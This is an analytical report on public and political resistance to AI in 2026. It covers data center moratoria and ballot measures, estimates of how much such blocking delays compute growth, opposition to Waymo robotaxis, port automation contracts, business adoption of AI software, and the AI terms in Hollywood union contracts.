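In most cases, state action against data centers has had a narrower effect than the headlines suggest. By June 2026, legislators in 14 states had considered moratoria, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Maine came closest to enacting one. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have halted new data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 and created a council to coordinate policy on them, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* describes. The governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay. The Next Web adds that she signed a separate law on tax incentives for data centers.

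New York became the first state to impose a data center moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year pause on July 14, 2026, for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. According to Brookings, the executive order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year, so it affects large projects that still need those permits. Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) describes the moratorium as a halt to construction. State officials will use the time to study environmental effects and write consistent standards.

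In *New York’s AI Data Center Moratorium*, the law firm Foley & Lardner expects the state's order to have little direct effect on national growth because developers had not been building many of the largest data centers there anyway. The firm thinks the order matters more as a precedent, and it lists Virginia and five other states whose legislators are considering similar restrictions. Restrictions in Virginia would be far more serious for developers because so much of the industry is already there.

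Texas has much more land and power to offer, so a ban on construction there would also matter a great deal, but the state has not imposed one. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving data centers' requests to connect to the electric grid until the state completes an audit. The freeze stops a developer that has land and a building permit but no approval to connect. It presumably has less effect on one that already has approval or plans to generate its own electricity. In the headline of its count, The Information still names Texas alongside New York as having joined the pushback.

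Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has instead offered faster permits, tax incentives and state help to developers that meet his standards. The state House voted 134–68 in June to write the standards into law, but the Senate did not act. This approach assumes that developers will build, and uses their impatience to get better terms.

The main federal proposal uses data centers as leverage over AI in general. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centers larger than 20 megawatts nationwide. Most local moratoria end on a fixed date or when officials have written zoning rules. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed a law regulating AI itself, including its software, to protect the public from its dangers.

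Congress had not passed a national moratorium on data centers by early December. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, several incoming House leaders urged one, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the floor. President Trump could still veto it. Brookings argues that moratoria may quiet local resistance for a while but won't slow projects already under way. It would prefer that officials use a pause to collect data and negotiate with the companies and residents.

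### Ballots and violence

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Data Center Watch had listed 17 measures in September, so either many more qualified late or the two organizations define such measures differently.

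The results are strong evidence that opponents can win local votes, but weaker evidence of how many projects will stop. The measures Data Center Watch described ranged from zoning and noise limits to financial guarantees for tax breaks. Some would require voters to approve each new project, which would let them block projects but doesn't block any yet. Data centers had less influence on races between candidates. In September, Data Center Watch found little evidence that a candidate's position on them consistently decided elections.

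A few people have used threats or violence. The most serious known attack is the shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's home in April 2026. Relae's third-quarter list attributes every stopped project to a denial, a zoning ban or a withdrawal, and none to violence. Violence might still have influenced some of those decisions, since an official who votes no out of fear may not admit it.

### Projects that moved

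Stopping a data center has less effect on compute if the project moves, as at least one clearly has. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, Tennessee. The institute points out that the same people still breathe the air and drink the water. It says developers sometimes respond to local opposition by looking for nearby places with weaker protections.

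Local officials seem to expect this. Superior, Wisconsin, passed its one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville also acted because developers were talking to its neighbors. A fight in one town can therefore make it harder to build in the next.

The industry's own lobbying supports the idea that projects move. Forkast reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned that measures like New York's could permanently divert investment to more permissive places. New York would then lose tax revenue, but the ban would have little effect on the total amount of compute.

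Andy Masley, a blogger who criticizes many environmental claims about data centers, thinks projects usually move rather than stop. He argues that data centers for training AI mostly need power and empty land, and that America has plenty of both. He estimates that all the data center buildings in 2028 will take up about as much space as Disney World. Counties often compete for projects that others have rejected, and his impression is that the big AI companies mostly go elsewhere without a fight.

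Saline Township is a counterexample to that last claim, since the developers went to court to build there. It better fits Schneier and Sanders's view that companies fight for the projects that matter to them and give up others. Miquel Vila, who leads Data Center Watch, expects both sides to rely more on lawyers as they gain experience, so cases like Saline may become more common.

A few documented moves can't show how often developers move canceled projects elsewhere. To find out, someone would have to follow each canceled project for several years and identify what its developer built instead. Even that might miss cases where a different company used the land, electricity or customers that the first one gave up.

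### Whether compute has grown less

Companies have not cut their overall spending in response to the backlash. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the largest US technology companies had set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers. Tom's Hardware reported that this total was 77% higher than the previous year's. By October, the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled as much as $740 billion, based on figures Fortune published that month.

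Construction also continued. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, October 2026) described the largest companies pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite new state restrictions. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reached a similar conclusion from the number of projects that had broken ground, while acknowledging that the delays, cancellations and moratoria were real. Forkast counts more than 700 data centers under construction in 38 states.

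Protest may still have had an effect, because companies might have built even more without it. Delays can also raise spending, since a developer may have to pay for a second site or its own power plant. The effects also take time to appear, because a data center typically takes one to two years to build, and a very large one up to three, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. xAI built Colossus in Memphis in only 122 days, but that was exceptional. Most of the projects that opponents stopped in 2026 would not have provided any compute until 2027 or later, so the amount available in December 2026 does little to show the effect of stopping them.

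According to one widely repeated estimate, opposition has "stranded" 38 gigawatts of planned data center capacity in North America, representing $380 billion of investment. Live in the Future attributes this estimate to Bernstein, an investment research firm, and compares it with the roughly 15 gigawatts of data centers now operating in the United States. It concludes that Americans have blocked 2.5 times as much compute as they currently run.

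This conclusion goes too far. The estimate includes capacity frozen by zoning disputes and regulation, and frozen projects can resume. It is also eight times the 4.7 gigawatts that Heatmap counted as canceled in 2025. "Stranded" may include delayed projects as well as blocked ones, since Data Center Watch's totals for both categories in 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to $354 billion, close to the $380 billion attributed to Bernstein. The match could be a coincidence, and the sum might count a project twice if it was delayed in both periods. But the 38 gigawatts more plausibly represents capacity that opponents have put in doubt than capacity they have eliminated. Comparing it with the capacity of operating data centers is misleading in any case, because developers never build everything they propose.

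Shortages make the effect of protest even harder to isolate, because a project can fail without anyone protesting. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) reports that a large number of data center projects were falling through by October 2026. Rogelberg lists regulatory requirements, limited utility capacity and an aging grid among the other obstacles. JPMorgan Chase expects the US grid to need more than $1 trillion of investment over ten years.

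If the supply of power limits how much can be built, stopping a project may not reduce total compute. Suppose a region can connect 2 gigawatts of new data centers a year, and developers have applied for 5. If opponents stop a 1-gigawatt project near the front of the line, the next applicant takes its place, and the region still adds 2 gigawatts. Opponents would have to stop more than 3 gigawatts of projects for the region to add less than 2. The same is true of scarce equipment, as long as another developer can use it.

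Protest and shortages are partly connected, though. When developers can't get enough electricity from the grid, they may propose their own gas plants, and TechSpot notes that these can provoke further opposition. In Texas, political pressure took the form of a freeze on grid connections, so a developer waiting there could accurately blame either the backlash or a lack of power.

The effect of stopping a data center also depends on its type. Masley thinks companies train the most advanced AI models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local refusal that has stopped one. If opponents mostly stop inference centers, which run trained models for users, AI services may become slower and more expensive while the models keep improving. But companies can switch computers between training and inference, so a shortage of inference capacity might still take some compute away from training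 if companies decided inference was more valuable.

### From lost capacity to lost time

According to Masley, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, estimates that a one-year ban on data centers in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that developers build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Masley considers this unrealistic, so he thinks the true delay would be shorter.

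A simple formula helps to show what such an estimate implies. Suppose the total capacity of AI data centers doubles every *D* months, and a ban permanently removes a share *f* of it without changing the growth rate. Capacity starts at 1 − *f* of what it would have been. To catch up with its original level, it has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), and the number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of that factor. The delay is therefore:

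delay = *D* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*))

If capacity doubles every 10 months, for example, losing 2% of it delays growth by 10 × log₂(1/0.98) = 0.29 months, or about 9 days. Losing 20% delays growth by about 3.2 months, and losing half delays it by 10 months.

| Capacity lost | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 days | 9 days | 16 days |
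| 5% | 16 days | 23 days | 41 days |
| 10% | 1.1 months | 1.5 months | 2.7 months |
| 20% | 2.3 months | 3.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 50% | 7 months | 10 months | 18 months |

These doubling times are assumptions. The delays are short because capacity grows so fast that it soon makes up for a modest loss. Epoch AI expects the growth of compute to slow as larger data centers take longer to build. If it does, each project that opponents stop will cause a longer delay.

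By the same formula, with a 10-month doubling time, Narayanan's estimate of a 5 to 10 hour delay corresponds to losing only 0.05% to 0.1% of total capacity. Losing a state that would have hosted 2% of the world's new capacity over a year would cause a much longer delay, about five days. Capacity grows by a factor of 2.3 in a year at that rate, so the year's additions make up about 56% of the total at the end of it, and losing 2% of them would mean losing 1.1% of the total.

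Narayanan may have been thinking of a state with very few data centers. He may also have assumed that AI progress depends only partly on compute, since researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computers. Either assumption would lower his estimate, as would a rush of construction after the ban ended. The estimate is plausible for New York, where developers were not planning much, but it would be a mistake to apply it to Virginia or Texas.

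The formula also gives a rough estimate of the delay from the project counts, assuming that all projects are the same size, that none relocate, and that losing a share of planned projects means losing the same share of total capacity. With a 10-month doubling time, Heatmap's 25 cancellations out of 770 planned projects would cause a delay of two weeks. If opponents had stopped all 99 contested projects, the delay would have been about two months. With Data Center Watch's figure of more than half, the delay would be more than 10 months if every affected project were lost.

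Two weeks is much closer to the truth for 2025, but it is probably still too high, because some of the canceled projects were speculative, others may have moved, and existing data centers kept running. The 10-month figure is wrong because it treats delayed projects as if nobody will ever build them.

A national moratorium would have a much larger effect. If it stopped half of the world's new capacity for a year, and nobody built that capacity abroad, total capacity at the end of the year would be 28% lower. If capacity doubles every 10 months, that is a delay of almost five months. Masley doubts that state bans accomplish much, but makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with strict controls on exports to China. Without such controls, companies could respond to a national ban as they do to a local one, by building elsewhere.

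## Driverless cars and robots: what has been blocked

Robotaxis, unlike data centers, have to be where their customers are, so people who object to them can attack the cars or persuade officials to keep them off the road. Waymo has lost a few cars to attacks and paid to clean others, but it has no paid service in New York or Massachusetts because officials have refused permission.

### Attacks on the cars

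On February 10, 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo. People smashed its windows, and someone threw in a firework that set the car on fire. The crowd made no known demand. Three weeks later, state regulators approved Waymo's plan to expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco.

In June 2025, people burned at least five Waymos in downtown Los Angeles during protests against federal immigration raids. Each car was worth $150,000 to $200,000 by estimates at the time, so five were worth up to $1 million. Waymo had a fleet of about 1,500. It stopped serving downtown for a while and restricted its service in San Francisco, where people were also protesting, but it expanded its Los Angeles service area within two weeks of the fires. The fires are weak evidence of hostility to AI, because the protests were about immigration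 and an empty car that stops for anyone who steps in front of it is easy to burn.

The Denver attacks look more like a grievance against robotaxis. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police believe one man has egged Waymos about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. He blocks a car with a Toyota Corolla, then throws the eggs. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that he traps the cars with cones, which their software treats as marking a closed area. The Corolla belongs to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, so he may be competing with Waymo for passengers, but nobody has confirmed his motive.

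Tangermann puts Waymo's total cost at roughly $2,000. Stumpf's "up to $2,000" could also mean the cost per car, but even then 30 eggings would cost no more than $60,000. Waymo took the affected cars out of service for cleaning and kept operating in Denver. Prosecutors said they did not think the man had committed a crime, because he had done no damage, but officials are still investigating.

Other people have slashed Waymos' tires and sprayed graffiti on them, and in July 2026 Los Angeles police arrested a man over an attack in East Hollywood, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). None of these attacks is known to have closed a service permanently.

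### One order from a regulator

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three Waymos had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and a day later another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

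Waymo's rides on city streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that only five of the company's 13 operating areas had freeway rides before the pause. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), the DMV has set no date for lifting the ban and wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

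The DMV's stated reason for this decision was a series of construction-zone incidents going back to May, so the decision shouldn't count as a victory for protesters. Waymo had already paused freeway rides once in 2026 because of the same problem. A widely circulated video of the highway patrol incident may have added pressure.

Unions cite road safety when they oppose robotaxis, while Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do. That average could be accurate even if the cars handle construction zones badly. Unlike Commonwealth Bank's chatbot, Waymo's cars need a permit for as long as they operate, so California could order restrictions on their freeway driving without deciding whether they are safer overall.

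### New York and Massachusetts

In her January 2026 budget proposal, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, included a plan to let companies apply to run pilot robotaxi services with no human operator in the car, but only outside New York City (Bloomberg Government, *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). She withdrew it on February 19. Her spokesperson said conversations with legislators and others had made it clear that "the support was not there" (Insurance Journal, *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal*, 2026). Waymo said it would try to win approval in the legislature instead (TTNews, *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*).

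In New York City, Waymo had permission to test eight cars with trained specialists behind the wheel. The city let that pilot expire on March 31, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has shown no eagerness to revive it, according to *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026). Opponents only needed the state's existing rules to stay in place and the city's permit to run out, so they did not have to defeat an application for a driverless service at either level.

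Boston's politicians objected to Waymo before it had announced any plan to launch there. The company had done some mapping and testing with human drivers, and the city council questioned it for four hours in July 2025. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* describes nearly unanimous hostility, mostly over jobs. When Waymo's representative mentioned the "Waymo Driver", the company's name for its software, Councilor Julia Mejia replied, "Waymo is not a driver. Waymo is a robot." The next day, Councilor Erin Murphy proposed requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, which would effectively ban robotaxis because the company would have to pay someone to sit in each car.

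The Teamsters, a union that represents truck and delivery drivers, backed a bill to apply the same rule across Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025) would bar autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers or goods unless a human operator is physically present and able to intervene. Supporters also tried to put the rule to voters through the *Initiative Petition for a Law Relative to the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose text closely matches the bill's. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts 2026 ballot measures* (2025) lists the petition among the proposals that did not reach the ballot.

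Massachusetts drivers got much of what they wanted. The governor's office had planned to legalize driverless ride services through the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in spring 2026 after labor leaders met the state's economic development secretary. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) credits the App Drivers Union in particular, which represents more than 70,000 drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft. The union is large enough for a governor to worry about its members' votes, so the drivers did not have to strike or win a vote.

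The campaign continued after that decision. In October 2026, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in neighboring Cambridge and warned a committee about the economic and safety risks (Petersen, 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

### Both sides are better at blocking

By May 2026, bills to expand the use of autonomous vehicles had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) attributes much of the blocking to groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. These groups raised concerns about jobs, road safety and local control.

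Opponents have been much less successful when they needed to pass a new law. California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required human drivers in autonomous trucks and other vehicles over 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a bill against large driverless trucks. Understanding AI reports that a Washington State bill to require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle failed to get out of committee in 2025.

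Minneapolis came close to passing such a rule in October 2026. Its council backed an ordinance requiring human monitors in driverless ride-hailing vehicles, though Mayor Jacob Frey had criticized it before the final vote, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Frey vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override him in a 7–5 vote, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

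The side that prefers the current law has the advantage, as Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts. Unions tend to win in states whose laws keep robotaxis out, and Waymo tends to win in states whose laws let them in. The number of stalled bills is therefore weak evidence of which side is more popular.

Newsom and Polis both leave office in January 2027, and their successors may be more willing to sign the Teamsters' bills.

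### Cities without a veto

City councils are among the most vocal opponents of robotaxis, but many have no power over them. A state can bar cities from making their own rules on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. California does this for autonomous vehicles, as San Diego's politicians found. Arizona does too, so Phoenix and its suburbs can't ban the cars.

In Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, people slashed the tires of Waymo's test vehicles, threw rocks at them and threatened the staff inside. Police recorded nearly two dozen such incidents in the two years to the end of 2018. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, and Phoenix is now one of its largest markets.

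City councils that can't block driverless cars sometimes block related projects that they do control. In 2023, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors unanimously refused to let Waymo build a 44-space parking lot on land the company owned. A retired Teamster had appealed the permit because he feared Waymo would later use the site for driverless deliveries. Waymo said it wanted the spaces for employees' cars. Understanding AI interprets the vote as a way for the supervisors to vent their frustration at having so little authority over robotaxis. A few months later, the state allowed Waymo to charge for rides in San Francisco despite the city's objections.

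San Diego's council passed a resolution in September 2026 asking for local control over autonomous vehicles (The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint, *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026), but it had even less effect. On October 14, Waymo announced that anyone in San Diego could now use its service (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Before the end of the month, the company was also expanding its territory there, as part of nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

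### Growth despite the refusals

Waymo had commercial services in five cities in August 2025. It had 14 by September 2026, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Other recent counts range from 13 to 15 areas. Stumpf reports that the cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and add about 4 million a week.

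The best figures for rides come from California, which requires companies to report them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month in the state so far. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, converts this to about 357,000 a week and notes that the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so mileage overstates how much people use them.

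National totals are less certain. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, asks in his headline whether Waymo provides 4 million rides a month, and passes on Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet in each city. Adding up the cities with specific figures gives these totals by state:

| State | Waymo cars, September 2026 (minimum estimate) |
|---|---|
| California | 2,100 |
| Arizona | 500 |
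| Texas | 450 |
| Florida | 250 |
| Georgia | 200 |
| Tennessee | 100 |
| **Total** | **3,600** |

California's 357,000 weekly rides average about 170 per car. If cars in other states are equally busy, the whole fleet provides roughly 600,000 rides a week, or 2.6 million a month. Waymo could reach 4 million a month only if its cars outside California were more than twice as busy as those in California, or if the fleet were much larger than Bloomberg's minimums.

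The table also shows that party politics alone doesn't explain the map. Understanding AI warned in 2025 that robotaxis might become common in Republican states and illegal in Democratic ones. New York and Massachusetts fit that warning, but about 58% of the cars in the table are in California, where Democrats control the government and many city politicians would restrict the cars if they could. California differs from New York mainly in that it created a permit system in the 2010s, before fleets were large enough to attract much opposition. Its governor also vetoed Teamsters-backed bills.

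So far, resistance has determined where robotaxis run more than whether they run. Waymo can send a car intended for New York to Tampa instead. If the company has fewer cars than it could use, a refusal in one place may hardly reduce its total rides. But people in New York City go without the service, including any who would have been safer in a Waymo.

Refusals will matter more to Waymo as it runs out of places that welcome it. Taxis and app-based cars in New York City make well over 500,000 trips a day, about ten times as many as Waymo makes in all of California. Even with plenty of cars, Waymo could not make up for being kept out of a market that large by expanding in smaller ones such as Tampa.

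### Robots that few outsiders see

Warehouse and factory robots far outnumber robotaxis but have not caused a larger backlash, so having a physical target is not enough to cause one. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 sites. Factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024.

Warehouse robots have provoked much less public conflict than Waymo's few thousand cars. Cities rarely hold hearings on what machines a warehouse may use, but in 2017 San Francisco's supervisors limited sidewalk delivery robots to nine citywide, when hardly any existed. Most of Amazon's American warehouse workers also have no union contract that could give them a say in how robots are used.

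Amazon can also reduce its need for workers without dismissing anyone. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company's automation team expected to eliminate the need for more than 160,000 new hires in the United States by 2027. According to internal documents, Amazon also considered avoiding the words "automation" and "AI" in public. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans. But if the forecast is right, most of the people Amazon would otherwise have hired will never know it.

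In January 2026, Hyundai Motor's strong union in South Korea said that no humanoid robot could enter its workplaces without an agreement between workers and management. Hyundai planned to use the robots first at a plant in the US state of Georgia, where that union doesn't represent the workers.

### Dockworkers with a veto

American ports are a better comparison because dockworkers on different coasts negotiated different contracts for similar work. Container terminals are fenced off, and few outsiders see how the cranes and vehicles inside them work.

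The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts. In June 2024 it called off contract talks over an automated gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, that processed trucks without union labor. About 45,000 members went on strike on October 1 and stopped container traffic at ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered raises of about 62% over six years, but the two sides postponed negotiations over automation.

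The dockworkers' union and port employers settled their dispute over automation in January 2025, a week before the strike could have resumed. The contract, which members approved in February, keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers may introduce partly automated machines, such as cranes that stack containers, but must meet staffing requirements that protect union jobs. The contract was a compromise, since the union's president, Harold Daggett, had demanded a ban on partial automation too, but it gives workers a veto over full automation until it expires in September 2030.

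West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which accepted automation in its 2008 contract in return for better pay and benefits. Terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now move containers with driverless vehicles. The contracts, and what each union chose to trade for them, can explain the difference between the coasts, but visibility can't, since the public sees little of the machinery on either coast.

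The dockworkers could also block automation without public sympathy, mainly because they could stop trade along two coasts at once. A single contract covers container ports from Maine to Texas, so employers can't avoid it by moving cargo from one of those ports to another. Most opponents of data centers lack the power to block every nearby site. The dockworkers did have some political support from President-elect Donald Trump, who said in December 2024 that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers.

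## AI software: how it spreads and where it has been restricted

Companies rarely have to tell outsiders when they start using AI software, so nobody can list deployments the way Data Center Watch lists building projects. The best evidence of how fast the software spreads comes from surveys.

### How many people and businesses use it

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The country has roughly six million businesses with employees, so the increase amounts to more than 400,000 businesses.

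Businesses adopted AI slightly faster than they had planned. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, only 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using it within six months.

Large companies are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of businesses using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of the workforce.

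Other figures are higher because they measure something else. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to companies. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp's index counts business purchases in Ramp's own transaction data. Records of actual payments have an advantage over surveys, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses.

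Surveys of individuals also show widespread but fairly light use. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks use among employees. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a national survey of adults under 65, in which generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours.

| Who | What counts as use | Share | When (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
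| US businesses | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% | Sep–Oct | Kent Applied |
| US businesses with 250+ employees | Same, average of six surveys | 40.7% | to Oct | Willison |
| Businesses in Ramp's data | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% | Sep | Benaich |
| US employees | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% | Aug | Gallup |
| US employees | At work, daily | 16% | Aug | Gallup |
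| Employed adults aged 18–64 | Generative AI for their job | 45.2% | May | Nordqvist |

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that outside work, about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Most of the other half have no plans to start. But six in ten adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Search companies added these summaries for everyone, so people who don't use chatbots can still get AI from a website they have used for years.

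### From a purchase to fewer hires

The Swedish payments company Klarna shows how buying software can reduce employment without any single event for people to oppose. In late 2023 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, stopped almost all hiring outside engineering because he expected AI to do more of the work. In early 2024 Klarna launched a chatbot built on OpenAI's models. A month later it announced that the chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents.

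Many of Klarna's human agents worked for outsourcing companies, so Klarna could cut their numbers by buying less of their time. Its own staff fell from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, largely because it didn't replace people who left.

Few people were in a position to stop this:

- Klarna's executives and directors could have decided against it.
- OpenAI could have refused to supply the model, although its competitors sold similar ones.
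- Swedish unions had won a collective agreement with Klarna in November 2023 by threatening to strike. Swedish law makes an employer with such an agreement negotiate before major changes, but the employer can go ahead if the talks fail.
- Data protection regulators could have intervened if Klarna had misused customers' information. Italy's regulator used this power against ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI made the service unavailable there for about four weeks.
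- Customers could have taken their business elsewhere.

Neither the outsourced agents nor the people Klarna would otherwise have hired had a say. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. It kept the chatbot, which the company estimated was doing the work of more than 850 agents by late 2025.

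Reduced hiring shows up in national data too, though the effect is small. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* describes an analysis of payroll records for 4.6 million workers by a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8% a year. Across workers of all ages, employment in exposed jobs shrank by 0.2%. A young applicant who gets no reply can't easily tell whether AI is the reason, and economists disagree about the cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York thinks the spread of remote work explains much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

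Most employers report that AI has had no effect on jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found AI-related job cuts at 2% of businesses. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not changed employment at their companies over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

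A simpler explanation, based on these figures, is that software draws fewer fights than data centers because most people haven't lost anything to it yet. If workers faced larger losses, they might find ways to resist that nobody has needed so far. Low resistance in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that people can't resist AI software.

### Writers and actors

Hollywood's screenwriters had leverage that Klarna's outsourced agents lacked, because the studios could not make scripted shows without them. In 2023 they went on strike for 148 days. Their contract prevents studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and studios must tell writers if material they are given is AI-generated. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won rights to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of a performer. Neither contract banned AI from film production.

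Both unions agreed to new contracts in 2026 without striking. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept its 2023 protections and added a rule on AI training. A studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the license and any payment to writers. The guild cannot block the license, and because studios generally own the copyright in the scripts they commission, writers cannot block it in court either.

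The WGA (2026) announced in April that just over 90% of those voting had approved the contract. Screen Daily reports that 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, about half as many as voted on the contract that ended the strike. Contracts that follow a long strike tend to get more attention, so the lower turnout doesn't show that writers cared less about AI.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated contract terms for synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that don't copy any particular actor. As TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* explains, a producer who wants to use one must show that it would bring "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. A replica can do much the same things, but the producer needs the actor's consent and must pay them. The contract doesn't define "significant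 additional value". If the union and the producer can't agree, an arbitrator can award damages, possibly more than an actor would have earned.

According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studios were reluctant to accept fixed rules for a technology with no established pattern of use, and the union expects the threat of arbitration to discourage them from using synthetic performers. But a studio willing to pay damages can still use one, whereas the East Coast dockworkers' contract prohibits fully automated terminals.

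Meanwhile, the studios have used more AI. eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) describes them partnering with AI start-ups and using the technology more openly. In late June 2026, almost 30 of 250 job openings at the major studios (about 12%) involved AI, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by Bahamonde (2026) in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza*. The listings can't show whether the new employees will replace anyone. The contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated "actress" that alarmed performers in 2025, came from a small production company in London.

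### Therapists and schools

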